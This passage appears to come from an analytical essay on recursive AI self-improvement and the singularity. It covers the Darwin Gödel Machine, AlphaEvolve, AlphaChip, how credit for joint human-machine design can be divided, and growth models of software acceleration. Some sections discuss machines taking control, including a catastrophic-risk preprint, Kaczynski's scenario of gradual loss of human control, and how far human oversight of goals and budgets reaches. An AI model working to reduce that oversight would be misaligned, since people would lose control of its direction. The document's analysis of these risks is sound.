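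The design also makes the identity problem harder. A parent stays in the archive unchanged and may have several children, so no individual agent ever gets better. The archive improves when a new agent outperforms its previous best, but the program that manages the archive never changes.

Later systems loosen some of these limits. Zhang and colleagues had assumed that an agent with a high coding score would also be good at improving agents. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley–Gödel Machine instead guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent and its descendants are. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a 2026 successor, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

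That removes one of the fixed parts, but it raises a difficulty that Yampolskiy credits to the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. If a system changes its own top level, it has no higher level to judge whether the change was good. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, changes were evaluated with tests and rules that people had fixed.

### A line of models

The self could instead be a series of models, each helping to build the next. Chalmers argued by induction that if every system can make a slightly more capable one, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. Yampolskiy notes that this argument depends on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system.

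He also reports a more formal version by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. Each program $P_i$ in the line outputs its successor $P_{i+1}$, which is better at achieving a fixed goal. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the programs can grow only very slowly. Anyone who has the first program and knows the number $n$ can run the chain and obtain the $n$th program, so a full description needs only those two things:

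$$K(P_n) \lesssim K(P_1) + \log_2 n$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest description. A million generations would add only about 20 bits. This doesn't cap what the programs can do, since a short program with plenty of time to run can be very capable. But it does mean that a sealed line of programs gains almost no knowledge, and real models are not sealed. They take in text, experimental results and feedback, much of which people produced or chose, and people also decide when to train the next model and on what.

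Human scientists usually build better AI by using better software tools. Yampolskiy calls this "indirect" recursive improvement, but he doubts that it is self-improvement, because the scientists themselves do not change. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, instead called such work a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has supplied one well-documented link in such a line. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The user provides a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores any result. AlphaEvolve then takes an earlier program from its database, shows it to a language model along with other past attempts, and asks for changes. It applies them, runs the scoring program, stores the result, and repeats the process. The first version used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash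 for many quick ideas and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved was a kernel, a small routine that runs constantly during the training of Gemini. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the kernel became 23 per cent faster and that Gemini's training time fell by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve itself uses Gemini, and Novikov and colleagues found that it works better with better models, so the improvement feeds back into the system that made it.

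The feedback is weak, though. If 23 per cent faster means that the kernel does the same work in $1/1.23$ of the time, its running time fell by about 19 per cent. Since this reduced total training time by only 1 per cent, the kernel must have taken up about a twentieth of the total, and even a kernel that took no time would have saved only about 5 per cent. The effect on the engineers may matter more. Google DeepMind reported that optimising a kernel took weeks of expert effort before AlphaEvolve and takes days of automated experiments with it, which frees the experts for other work.

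People also do more than supply a scoring program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months finding out which constraints and rewards would guide it towards valid solutions. AlphaEvolve only works where a computer can do the scoring, so Novikov and colleagues rule out problems that need experiments done by hand.

### A set of research services

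Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that recursive improvement doesn't need a self-improving machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, he treats AI research as a collection of tasks that separate AI services could take over, such as searching for better network designs or testing systems. A service that found better training methods would lead to better services of every kind, including research services, and no service would have to alter itself.

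He assumes that advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks. The parts of AI research that machines do not yet do are human tasks, so he concludes that these advances will gradually automate and speed up all of AI research. The logic is valid, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption. Someone who thinks that a few research tasks will always need people can reject it.

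Drexler saw a practical advantage in keeping development separate from use. A translation service might need vast knowledge of the world, but it doesn't need the machinery that builds AI systems, and its makers can test a stable product thoroughly before releasing it. He expected people to keep defining the tasks and search spaces, and making the fundamental innovations, "for some time to come". AlphaEvolve fits this description well, since its users define the task by writing the scoring program and the search space by marking the code that may change.

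In a later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler holds that self-transforming agents have "no natural role in recursive improvement". The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment is consistent with this view, although it looks like a counterexample. Comparison systems with a fixed improver stalled, but this showed only that it helps to keep upgrading the improver, and a separate service could do the upgrading.

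### A whole industry

The last and largest candidate includes chips as well as software. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill separate three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip technology, and increases chip production. An explosion could run on the first loop alone, on the first two, or on all three, which they call a "full-stack" intelligence explosion.

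Each successive loop automates more of the work that people do. With only the software loop, people still design the chips, build the factories and generate the power. With the second loop, AI designs the chips, but people still make them. A full-stack explosion would also have to automate much of the physical work, and people might then contribute little beyond money, land and permission. The loops would probably run at very different speeds, because software changes can spread in days, whereas a chip factory takes years to build.

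Yampolskiy reports an argument by the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to improve itself, because it couldn't compete with a specialist such as Intel. If Hall is right, the whole economy of specialists improves AI most effectively, and most of those specialists still employ people.

AlphaEvolve already performs a small part of the second loop. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, it found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, and the chip designers checked the change before putting it into an upcoming design. A year later, Google DeepMind wrote in an update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), that the system's algorithms now run across critical parts of the company's infrastructure. A repost of the update adds that the company's engineers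 regularly use AlphaEvolve in designing the next generation of those chips.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* uses a still broader definition, treating recursive improvement as a property of technology in general. On this view, people can largely choose whether to guide AI-driven improvement closely or leave it alone. But technology in this broad sense has been improving itself since people first made stone tools, so its self-improvement doesn't mark a break, just as the combined wisdom of humanity didn't mark one for Vinge.

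### Who chose the goal, the test and the budget

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October preprint about catastrophic risk, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that recursive improvement can occur in a system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, and does not require one AI to rewrite itself. They argue that the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for further improvement, and that machines doing a growing share of the work does not establish this.

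They reserve the term "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for a stronger case, in which AI systems do much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing successive improvements, with limited human direction. They accept that such a process may still depend on human infrastructure, but "the degree and location of human involvement must be specified". For the two systems described here, the specification looks like this:

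| Part of the work | Darwin Gödel Machine | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | People: better coding | People: the user states the problem |
| Choosing the test | People: two existing benchmarks | People: the user writes the scoring program |
| Training the language model | People at AI companies, with their tools | People at Google, with some help from AlphaEvolve |
| Proposing and writing changes | Machine | Machine |
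| Running the test | Machine | Machine |
| Picking which versions to build on | Machine, by rules that people fixed | Machine, by rules that people designed |
| Setting the computing budget | People: 80 rounds, with time limits | People: Google or the user |
| Putting the result to use | Nobody: it stayed in the laboratory | People, after checks such as the chip designers' |

Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that AlphaEvolve made useful contributions in particular settings but fell short of autonomous, open-ended self-improvement. The table supports this conclusion, which also holds for the Darwin Gödel Machine. However, they do not say how much work counts as "much" or how little direction counts as "limited", so another reader could accept their definition and still disagree about whether the next system meets it.

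Location may be the more important of their two requirements. If a Darwin Gödel Machine chose its own goals and wrote its own tests, but stopped after every round until a technician pressed a key, people would take part 80 times, far more often than in the real one. They would still have much less say in what it became.

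## Dividing credit between people and machines

The technician who presses a key after every round is easy to exclude when assigning credit, because a timer could do the same job. Most joint work between people and machines is harder to divide. The strongest objection to defining the singularity by who produces the technology is that people and machines have designed machines together for decades, each depending on the other, and no fact about this work determines how much credit each deserves. If that is right, the question of when machines take over the design work has no answer, even with better measurement.

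### Bees, toolmakers and chips

People discussed machines that help make machines long before computers existed. In June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machinery in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon*, whose narrator translates a treatise on machines by a scholar of an imaginary country. The scholar considers the objection that machines cannot be a form of life because they have no reproductive system, and replies that other machines make nearly every machine. He grants that people have to help, but points out that red clover also needs bumblebees to carry its pollen, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. He counts the bee as part of the clover's reproductive system and suggests that people may be part of the machines' system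 in the same way. He adds that a steam engine doesn't have to build a whole steam engine, since each of its parts has its own machines that make it.

*Erewhon* is a satire, but Alan Turing took its idea seriously. He cited it in 1951, in a passage that Danaylov quotes, when he predicted that machines would at some stage take control. The comparison with the bee is imperfect because a bee doesn't design clover, while engineers did design the steam engines of Butler's day. The lathes only cut what the engineers had drawn, so machines had a share in manufacture but not in invention. The comparison does show that something can reproduce even if it needs a helper, so machines' dependence on people is a weak reason for giving people all the credit.

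In a report on augmenting the human intellect, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), whose team later developed the computer mouse, proposed a research group that would build computer aids for programmers. The group would start with aids for its own kind of programming and use each new aid to build the next. He labelled his diagram of this loop "Regeneration". Later, one team would keep making tools for the researchers, and another would turn the results into systems for everyone else. Users would get a basic tool kit and a toolmaker's kit for extending the system to suit their own work. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* quotes the computer scientist Andy van Dam, who recalled in 2008 that the people in the laboratory "had built tools to build tools". The Institute likewise urges organisations to improve the way they improve.

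Engelbart thought the human mind had never been unaided. He wrote that language, tools and learned methods already augment our intellects and depend on one another within a single system. A programmer without any of them could not program at all.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that Engelbart's loop was too weak to take off. As *SEQ RERUN: Engelbart* summarises the argument, the mouse made people more productive, but it didn't make them much better at producing further gains. That is a good reason not to call the project an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't help divide the credit, because even a weak loop mixes the contributions of people and tools a little more with each cycle.

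Chip design is now the clearest example of such a loop. In 1993 Vinge included computer-aided design among the tools that already spared people most "low-level drudgery". Nobody could place the billions of transistors on a modern processor by hand, so engineers use computers running on existing chips to lay out new ones. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) described a Google program for floorplanning, which means deciding where the parts of a chip should go. They reported that in less than six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat human ones on power, performance and area.

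Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) gives the method its present name and explains how it works:

1. AlphaChip practises on blocks from earlier generations of Google's AI chips, such as memory controllers.
2. For a new block, it starts with a blank grid.
3. It places one component at a time until none is left.
4. It then receives a reward, a score for the quality of the finished layout, and learns from it.

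By 2024, three successive generations of Google's TPU chips had used AlphaChip's layouts, and AlphaChip designed a larger share of the floorplan in each generation. Its layouts also needed less wire on average than those of Google's design team.

AlphaChip decides where a chip's components go, but it is given the components, their connections, and the criteria for comparing layouts. Google calls the layouts "superhuman", but that claim is disputed. In isof4ult's forum thread about the announcement, a commenter lists three critical papers, one by a Google researcher. Judging by their titles, the papers seem to question whether AlphaChip beats other methods. That matters to anyone buying the software, but AlphaChip would still have produced the layouts even if they were mediocre.

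Chips with these layouts train Gemini, which AlphaEvolve uses, and AlphaEvolve has suggested a change to a circuit in a later chip. Engineers chose the goals and checked the results. Whether people or machines designed the later chip depends on how far back one traces its history.

### Why joint work has no single correct split

Vinge suggested letting teams of a person and a computer enter chess tournaments, hoping they would play better than either could alone. If such a team wins, it isn't obvious how much credit the computer deserves. A worked example shows why more information wouldn't necessarily help us decide.

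Suppose a company's engineers could design 10 chips a year without machines, while the machines could design none without the engineers. Together they design 100 a year, and the machines do 90 of the 100 tasks in each design. How much of the output is due to the machines?

If credit is divided by counting tasks, the machines get 90 per cent. Another method is to remove one side and see how much output the company loses. Without the machines, output falls from 100 chips to 10, so the machines again seem responsible for 90 per cent. Without the people, it falls to zero, which makes the people responsible for 100 per cent. These shares add up to 190 per cent because 90 of the chips need both sides, and the method credits them in full to each.

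The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way round this double counting in 1953. Let the contributors join one at a time, note how much output each adds on joining, and take the average over every possible order. The result is the Shapley value. Here there are only two orders:

| Order of joining | People add | Machines add |
|---|---|---|
| People first, then machines | 10 | 90 |
| Machines first, then people | 100 | 0 |
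| Average (Shapley value) | 55 | 45 |

If $v$ stands for the output of a group, $P$ for people and $M$ for machines, the machines' value is

$$\phi_M = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,v(P,M) - v(P)\,] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - 10) = 45$$

With two contributors, this means each side keeps what it could produce alone and gets half of the rest. People keep their 10 chips and get half of the other 90.

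Shapley proved that no other rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions. For instance, the shares must add up to the total, and two contributors who always add the same amount must get the same share. But the equal split of those 90 chips comes from the conditions, so even a complete record of every keystroke and calculation in the company wouldn't show that half of the 90 were the machines' work.

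The answer also depends on how one counts the contributors. If the people are divided into designers and technicians, and the company can produce nothing without both, there are three contributors and six possible orders. The machines add 90 chips if they join last, which happens in a third of the orders, and otherwise nothing, so their value falls to 30. If the people are instead treated as one group and the machines are divided into hardware and software, each useless without the other, the machines' combined value rises to 60. The machines' share is therefore 30, 45 or 60 per cent depending on the grouping, although the company produces the same chips in the same way.

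A company could still sensibly use the Shapley value to divide a bonus, provided that everybody agreed beforehand who the contributors were. It even seems to offer a sharp threshold for a takeover. Subtracting the people's value from the machines' gives

$$\phi_M - \phi_P = v(M) - v(P)$$

so the machines' share passes one half exactly when they could produce more alone than people could alone. As long as machines alone produce nothing, they can't get more than half, even if they do 999 tasks in every thousand.

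Credit is hard to divide because nobody observes what people or machines would produce alone. It's also unclear what "alone" means. Engineers without machines might or might not keep their slide rules, and machines without people might or might not start with a full set of spare parts. Engelbart proposed a test that is easier to carry out, seeing whether programmers worked faster with his aids than without them. This measures what the aids add to a group of people but doesn't divide credit for the result between the people and the aids.

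### Four rules for drawing the line

A definition of the singularity based on who produces the technology could use a single criterion instead of dividing credit into shares. The criterion might be who performs the steps, who sets the goal, who could disappear without stopping progress, or who understands the result.

The most natural way to divide credit is probably by who performs the steps, and AI companies have begun to publish automation shares of this kind. But there is no natural way to decide what counts as one step, and the shares depend on that choice. Designing a block of a chip might involve 20 tasks, with AlphaChip doing one of them, the layout, by placing 500 components. If the layout counts as one step, the machine does 5 per cent of the work. If each placement counts as a step, it does 500 of 519 steps, or about 96 per cent.

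One could weight each step by the time a person would need to do it. This helps, but by that measure computers had taken over much of engineering by the 1960s, because they could do a month's arithmetic in a minute. Counting steps may also understate the importance of those still done by people. Vinge saw automation as leaving the truly productive work to a "steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity", so a few people could do a small share of the steps and still make most of the important choices.

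Crediting whoever sets the goal accounts for those choices better. People decided what AlphaChip's reward and the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests would measure, so both count as human work under this rule. The rule fails for more capable machines. Suppose Good's ultraintelligent machine is as docile as he hoped, and somebody tells it to build better machines. It then produces a thousand generations of technology that no person could have thought of. Since a person set the goal, all of this would be human-produced, and the event Good described would never count as a takeover. We don't usually credit people this way. If a duke commissions a portrait and chooses its subject, we still credit the painter with making it.

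It can also be hard to tell whether people are still setting the goals. Vinge wrote that people are "the initiators" of the singularity and compared them to whatever sets off an avalanche, which need not control where the snow goes. In his manifesto, which Danaylov also quotes, Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, described a more gradual loss of control. People accept more and more of the machines' decisions because they bring better results, until the decisions are too complex for anyone to make without them. People could then still approve every goal while having very little control over what the goals are.

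The removal rule avoids the problem of who is really choosing, because it depends only on what happens when one side is gone. Blake Elias applies it in a blog essay in which he calls the term "technological singularity" imprecise and unhelpful. He expects technological growth would stop if all humans vanished right now. Data centres would rust, factories would shut down, and driverless taxis would run low on charge with no supervisors to tell them what to do next. People are therefore still necessary to technology, although Elias thinks this might soon change.

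Elias thinks that people could become necessary to technology without deciding where it goes. Their position would be similar to that of gut microbes, which a person would struggle to survive without. The microbes have some influence on mood and appetite, but it would be a stretch to say that they run the person's life. In one sense, Elias thinks people are already in this position, because societies, more than individuals, create technology, and no individual controls a society, nor does a society control itself.

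This is a serious problem for the removal rule. If gut microbes don't get credit for a symphony merely because the composer would have died without them, then people don't get credit for a machine's inventions merely because it needs them to keep the power on. The rule can also be applied to removing machines. The scholar in *Erewhon* supposes that people lose all their machines and all knowledge of how to make them, and reckons that the human race would be extinct in six weeks. If being necessary were enough, people and machines would each have deserved full credit in Butler's time, which is the 190 per cent problem again.

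Elias's test also treats inventors and electricians alike, because it removes everyone at once. In a milder version, only the researchers and designers disappear. Machines might spend decades able to pass this version but not Elias's, inventing on their own while people ran the mines and factories. Both versions also need to specify how long progress must continue. If everyone had vanished while the Darwin Gödel Machine was running, it might have produced a few better agents before the power failed. Few people would call that technology progressing without people, but most would if the progress lasted a century.

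Elias proposes replacing the singularity with a transition from "dead" to "living" technology. Today's products are allopoietic, which means they make things other than themselves, as a car factory makes cars. They would become living once they were autopoietic, able to produce and maintain themselves as a cell does. He calls this transition more precise and speaks of it as a moment. Elsewhere, though, he describes the changes ahead as continuous and denies that any single event separates a time of human control from a time without it. His own transition also looks continuous, because a robot factory that makes 60 per cent of its own spare parts is closer to being autopoietic than one that makes 10 per cent, and even a living cell takes in materials from outside.

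One way to divide credit is by who understands the result. This fits Sean Arnott's definition in Danaylov's list, which places the singularity at the point where our creations understand us better than we understand them. But a technology isn't machine-produced just because people don't understand it. Smiths made good steel for many centuries without knowing what carbon did to iron, and they still deserve credit for it. In large projects, it is also unclear whose understanding counts. Probably no single engineer understands every part of a modern processor, although a company's engineers may do so between them.

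Engelbart expected people to work with things they couldn't fully understand. He imagined a computer holding a structure of ideas in a form "essentially incomprehensible to a human" and displaying whichever feature its user wanted to see. AlphaChip's layouts are somewhat similar. An engineer can measure the wires and check that a layout meets its requirements without knowing why one component is to the left of another. AlphaChip may well not understand why either, in which case nobody gets credit for the layout under this rule.

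### Dusk

The table applies the rules to four cases, some of which they disagree about, in order of how much the machines do. In the third case, Good's docile machine does all the inventing on human orders, while people run the factories. In the last, machines maintain and improve themselves long after people are gone.

| Rule | Engineers with pencils and drawing boards | A chip block with an AlphaChip layout | Good's docile machine | Machines in a world without people |
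|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who performs the steps | People | Both: it depends how one counts | Machines do the inventing | Machines |
| Who sets the goal | People | People | People | Machines |
| Who could disappear without stopping progress | Not the people | Neither, at the present pace | Not the people, if factory workers count | The people already have |
| Who understands the result | People, for the most part | People in part | Machines | Machines, if anyone |

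A defender of the definition can reply that the outer columns clearly differ even without an exact line between them, just as noon differs from midnight though nobody can name the second at which day becomes night. The demand for an exact line resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, so by repeating the step one can "prove" that a single grain is a heap. Most people rightly conclude that the word "heap" is vague but still usable.

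The reply holds in extreme cases. People produced the steam engine, and in a world without people they would no longer be producing anything. The definition therefore has a meaning, and critics go too far if they say that joint design makes the whole distinction empty. The reply also allows some comparisons between the extremes. Even without an exact boundary between human and machine work, it is clear that machines play a larger part in chip design than they did in 1962.

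The comparison with dusk fails when somebody wants a date. "I'll be there at dusk" is useful because dusk lasts for perhaps an hour. People and computers have been designing computers together for more than half a century and may continue for a good while, so a forecaster learns almost nothing from "during the period of joint design".

Astronomers can time dusk more exactly by using the convention that civil twilight ends in the evening when the centre of the sun is six degrees below the horizon. Six degrees is a choice, but everyone who uses it measures the same angle. A similar convention for machine-produced technology would first have to settle what to measure. In the worked example, the company's machines do 90 per cent of the tasks, but they set none of the goals and would produce nothing without people. They have therefore passed one half by a count of tasks, but not by any measure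 based on goals or on what they could produce alone. The machines' share of tasks could also fall again if people found new kinds of work, whereas the sun keeps sinking until night.

The choice of rule would matter little if the change were abrupt. If machines went from assisting engineers to running the world's industry in a month, every rule would give nearly the same date. Vinge expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution and perhaps to surprise even the researchers who caused it. If it is gradual instead, two people looking at the same laboratory could disagree about whether the explosion is already under way. Someone who goes by the steps and someone who goes by removal could even make accurate forecasts that were thirty years apart.

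## Whether growth rates give a sharper threshold

We can avoid the argument over who deserves credit for a technology by testing whether technical progress now speeds itself up, with each round of improvement making the next one quicker. This test is the same whether the designers are engineers, machines or a mixture, and the result may even be a measurable number. Most work on this question concerns AI software, because better AI can do part of the research that leads to better AI.

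### Help with part of the work

A machine can be very useful to researchers without making progress speed itself up. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and machines remove a fraction $f$ of that time. The project now takes $1-f$ times as long, so research runs faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

If coding takes 30 of the 100 days and machines remove 80 per cent of it, they save 24 days, so $f = 0.24$ and research runs only $1/0.76$, or about 1.32, times as fast. Machines that did all the coding instantly would raise the factor only to 1.43, because the other 70 days of planning, reading and waiting for experiments would remain. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes the same calculation for algorithms. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's processes but not the rest, the algorithm can run at most ten times as fast.

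The formula may slightly underestimate the speedup, because people change what they do when part of their work becomes much faster. A laboratory where coding takes almost no time would probably choose projects that need a lot of code and little waiting. But the gain still comes only once. A team that works at 1.32 times its old speed both this year and next isn't accelerating, and it won't unless better machines keep reducing the time its work takes.

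### Closing the loop

Now suppose that machines do all the research on AI software. Economists usually begin with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let $A$ be the level of AI software, on a scale where doubling $A$ lets the same computers do the work of twice as many researchers, and let $L$ be the amount of research labour. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,L^{a}A^{1-b}$$

where $k$ is a constant. The exponent $a$ is the return to research labour. If $a = 0.6$, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work or wait for the same results. The exponent $b$ is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and $b$ above zero, $A$ still grows, but by a smaller percentage each year.

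When machines supply all the labour, $L$ grows in proportion to $A$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1+a-b}$$

Each time $A$ doubles, the larger machine workforce multiplies the growth rate by $2^a$, but the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides it by $2^b$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{b-a}$ times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if $a$ is larger than $b$, which is usually written as $r = a/b > 1$.

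Take $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.5$, so that $r = 1.2$, with a first doubling of six months. The second doubling takes 5.6 months and the eleventh takes three. The doublings shrink so steadily that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time:

$$\frac{6}{1 - 2^{-0.1}} \approx 90 \text{ months} \approx 7.5 \text{ years}$$

If $b$ is 0.7 instead, $r$ is about 0.86 and each doubling takes 7 per cent longer than the last, so the eleventh takes a year. Software keeps improving indefinitely, but at a slowing rate.

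| Improvement in software | $b = 0.5$, $r = 1.2$ | $b = 0.6$, $r = 1$ | $b = 0.7$, $r \approx 0.86$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold (10 doublings) | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7.0 years |
| About a millionfold (20 doublings) | 5.6 years | 10 years | 20.9 years |
| About a billionfold (30 doublings) | 6.5 years | 15 years | 48.8 years |

The value of $r$ determines whether the doublings get shorter, but not how quickly. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.25$, $r$ is again 1.2, but the model takes nearly 15 years to reach infinity if the first doubling takes as long as before.

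### What it means for a model to reach infinity

No software will ever be infinitely good, so the equation must stop describing the world before the date at which it reaches infinity. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. The model described past growth reasonably well but was a very poor forecast, and it gave no indication of when growth would stop following the curve.

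As Sandberg noted, hardly anyone who predicts a singularity expects anything to become infinite. Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that many who predict one expect only exponential growth, such as $2^t$, which is finite at every date.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) defends using models that reach infinity to mark a change of regime. It distinguishes a weak singularity, where machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, where machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. The strong definition avoids disputes over which score counts as exceeding human intelligence, because a quantity approaching infinity passes every finite score.

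His model has two stages. At first, human engineers with a constant intelligence $H$ improve the AI. Once the AI is as intelligent as they are, it takes over as the engineer:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cHA \quad \text{(human engineers)}, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = cA^2 \quad \text{(AI engineers)}$$

The first equation gives exponential growth and the second reaches infinity. Kendiukhov used processor speed, which doubled every 18 months, as a crude measure of intelligence, and assumed that people were 100 times ahead of machines in 2019. On these assumptions, machines catch up after about 10 years, which is the weak singularity, and the strong singularity follows 2.2 years later. He called the total of about 12 years a lower bound, partly because a computer as fast as a brain would not automatically be as intelligent. The gap between the two singularities is short because $A^2$ is a generous assumption.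 In the earlier notation, it requires $a - b = 1$, which holds if twice as many researchers always work twice as fast and ideas never get harder to find.

Kendiukhov tried a weaker assumption, in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the AI's intelligence. The percentage growth rate then keeps rising for ever, but $A$ is finite at every date. The thresholds for acceleration and for infinity are therefore distinct, although they coincide in the simple equation with $a$ and $b$.

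He also added random shocks to the second stage. In one set of simulations, the smooth version reached infinity after 25 periods. The versions with shocks took anywhere from 25 to 200 periods, and some had still not reached infinity when the simulation ended at 200. Large shocks could also make this kind of growth look merely exponential, so an observer might not recognise it from the data.

### Estimates of $r$

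If research effort and software both grow at steady rates, $r$ is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate $r$ from the history of human research, using people as a stand-in for machines. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI for computer vision (programs' ability to recognise images) and make five adjustments to it, mostly by judgement.

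| Step | Estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figure for how efficiently vision models train | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after training, for instance by fine-tuning | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would have no new, larger machines on which to find easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns would worsen over time, as in most other fields | 1.2 |

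Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 60 per cent. Each adjustment is larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1, so a moderate error in any of them could move the estimate across the threshold. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, make a similar criticism of earlier estimates, which put a substantial probability on values above 1 for vision, language models and reinforcement learning. They think the data are weak and the models misspecified, and they recommend experiments instead.

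Full automation would also give research a large one-time speedup, whatever the value of $r$. Davidson and Houlden suppose that 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher. They estimate that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

This push could easily matter more than the threshold. Suppose one laboratory becomes 8 times as fast and has an $r$ of 0.9, while another becomes twice as fast and has an $r$ of 1.1. Only the second has a process that speeds itself up. But with $a = 0.3$, Davidson and Houlden's median assumption, the first laboratory is faster at every level of software until the software has doubled about 33 times. By then the software would be more than eight billion times as good, and it might already have reached its limits. Davidson and Houlden guess those limits lie between 6 and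 16 factors of ten beyond the first fully automated research.

In their simulations, $r$ falls in equal steps as software approaches its limit, so progress slows down before the end even if it accelerates at first. They find a chance of about 60 per cent that AI would make at least three years of progress, at recent rates, within one year, and a chance of about 20 per cent that it would make ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact figures.

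### How strong the loops are now

Davidson and Houlden describe a future in which machines do all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain acceleration while people still do some of the research. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI can maintain it without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They distinguish this from AI being able to do research as well as people at the same cost, and from an intelligence explosion, a term they reserve for a mathematical model that reaches infinity in finite time.

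The economists avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of them explain that some writers apply the term to any feedback. Others require feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or growth that needs no people.

Cunningham and colleagues work with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Acceleration requires that a 1 per cent rise in the level of software raise the rate of improvement by more than 1 per cent. In the equation above, that elasticity is $1 + a - b$, so the condition is again that $r$ exceeds 1. For a laboratory with both people and machines, they split the condition into three factors:

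$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effort gained from capability} \times \text{capability gained from efficiency} > 1$$

They estimate the first factor at about 1, because both the efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to research have roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the index, so the factor is 6.5. The middle factor must then exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to increase research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

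To see how close the laboratories are, Cunningham and colleagues compare two models from Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the more recent Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Evidence that AI helped engineers at the start of this period was inconclusive. Anthropic's staff later reported that it made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that comes to

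$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and labour is only one input to research, so the true value is probably lower still. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening.

An average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If AI gave no help over the first eight points and all of the fourfold gain came over the last eight, each of those later points would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. But if the true gain was only twofold, the same calculation gives 9 per cent again. The conclusion therefore depends on figures that nobody outside the companies can check, including how the gain was spread over time. The METR note calls the calibration "very loose" and says its authors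 can't rule out a substantial acceleration. Their paper asks the companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI labour, which would help settle the matter.

### Diminishing returns

Walsh expected in 2016 that machines would surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. One of his reasons is that each improvement may be smaller than the last. If a machine improves by half its original ability, then a quarter, then an eighth, it can keep improving forever without reaching twice its original ability.

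Walsh's series shows that endless self-improvement need not lead far, but the example has a ceiling built into it. In the growth model, a $b$ above zero also means diminishing returns, yet software still improves without limit. Its improvement accelerates if the supply of research labour grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The series gives no evidence about whether AI software has a low ceiling.

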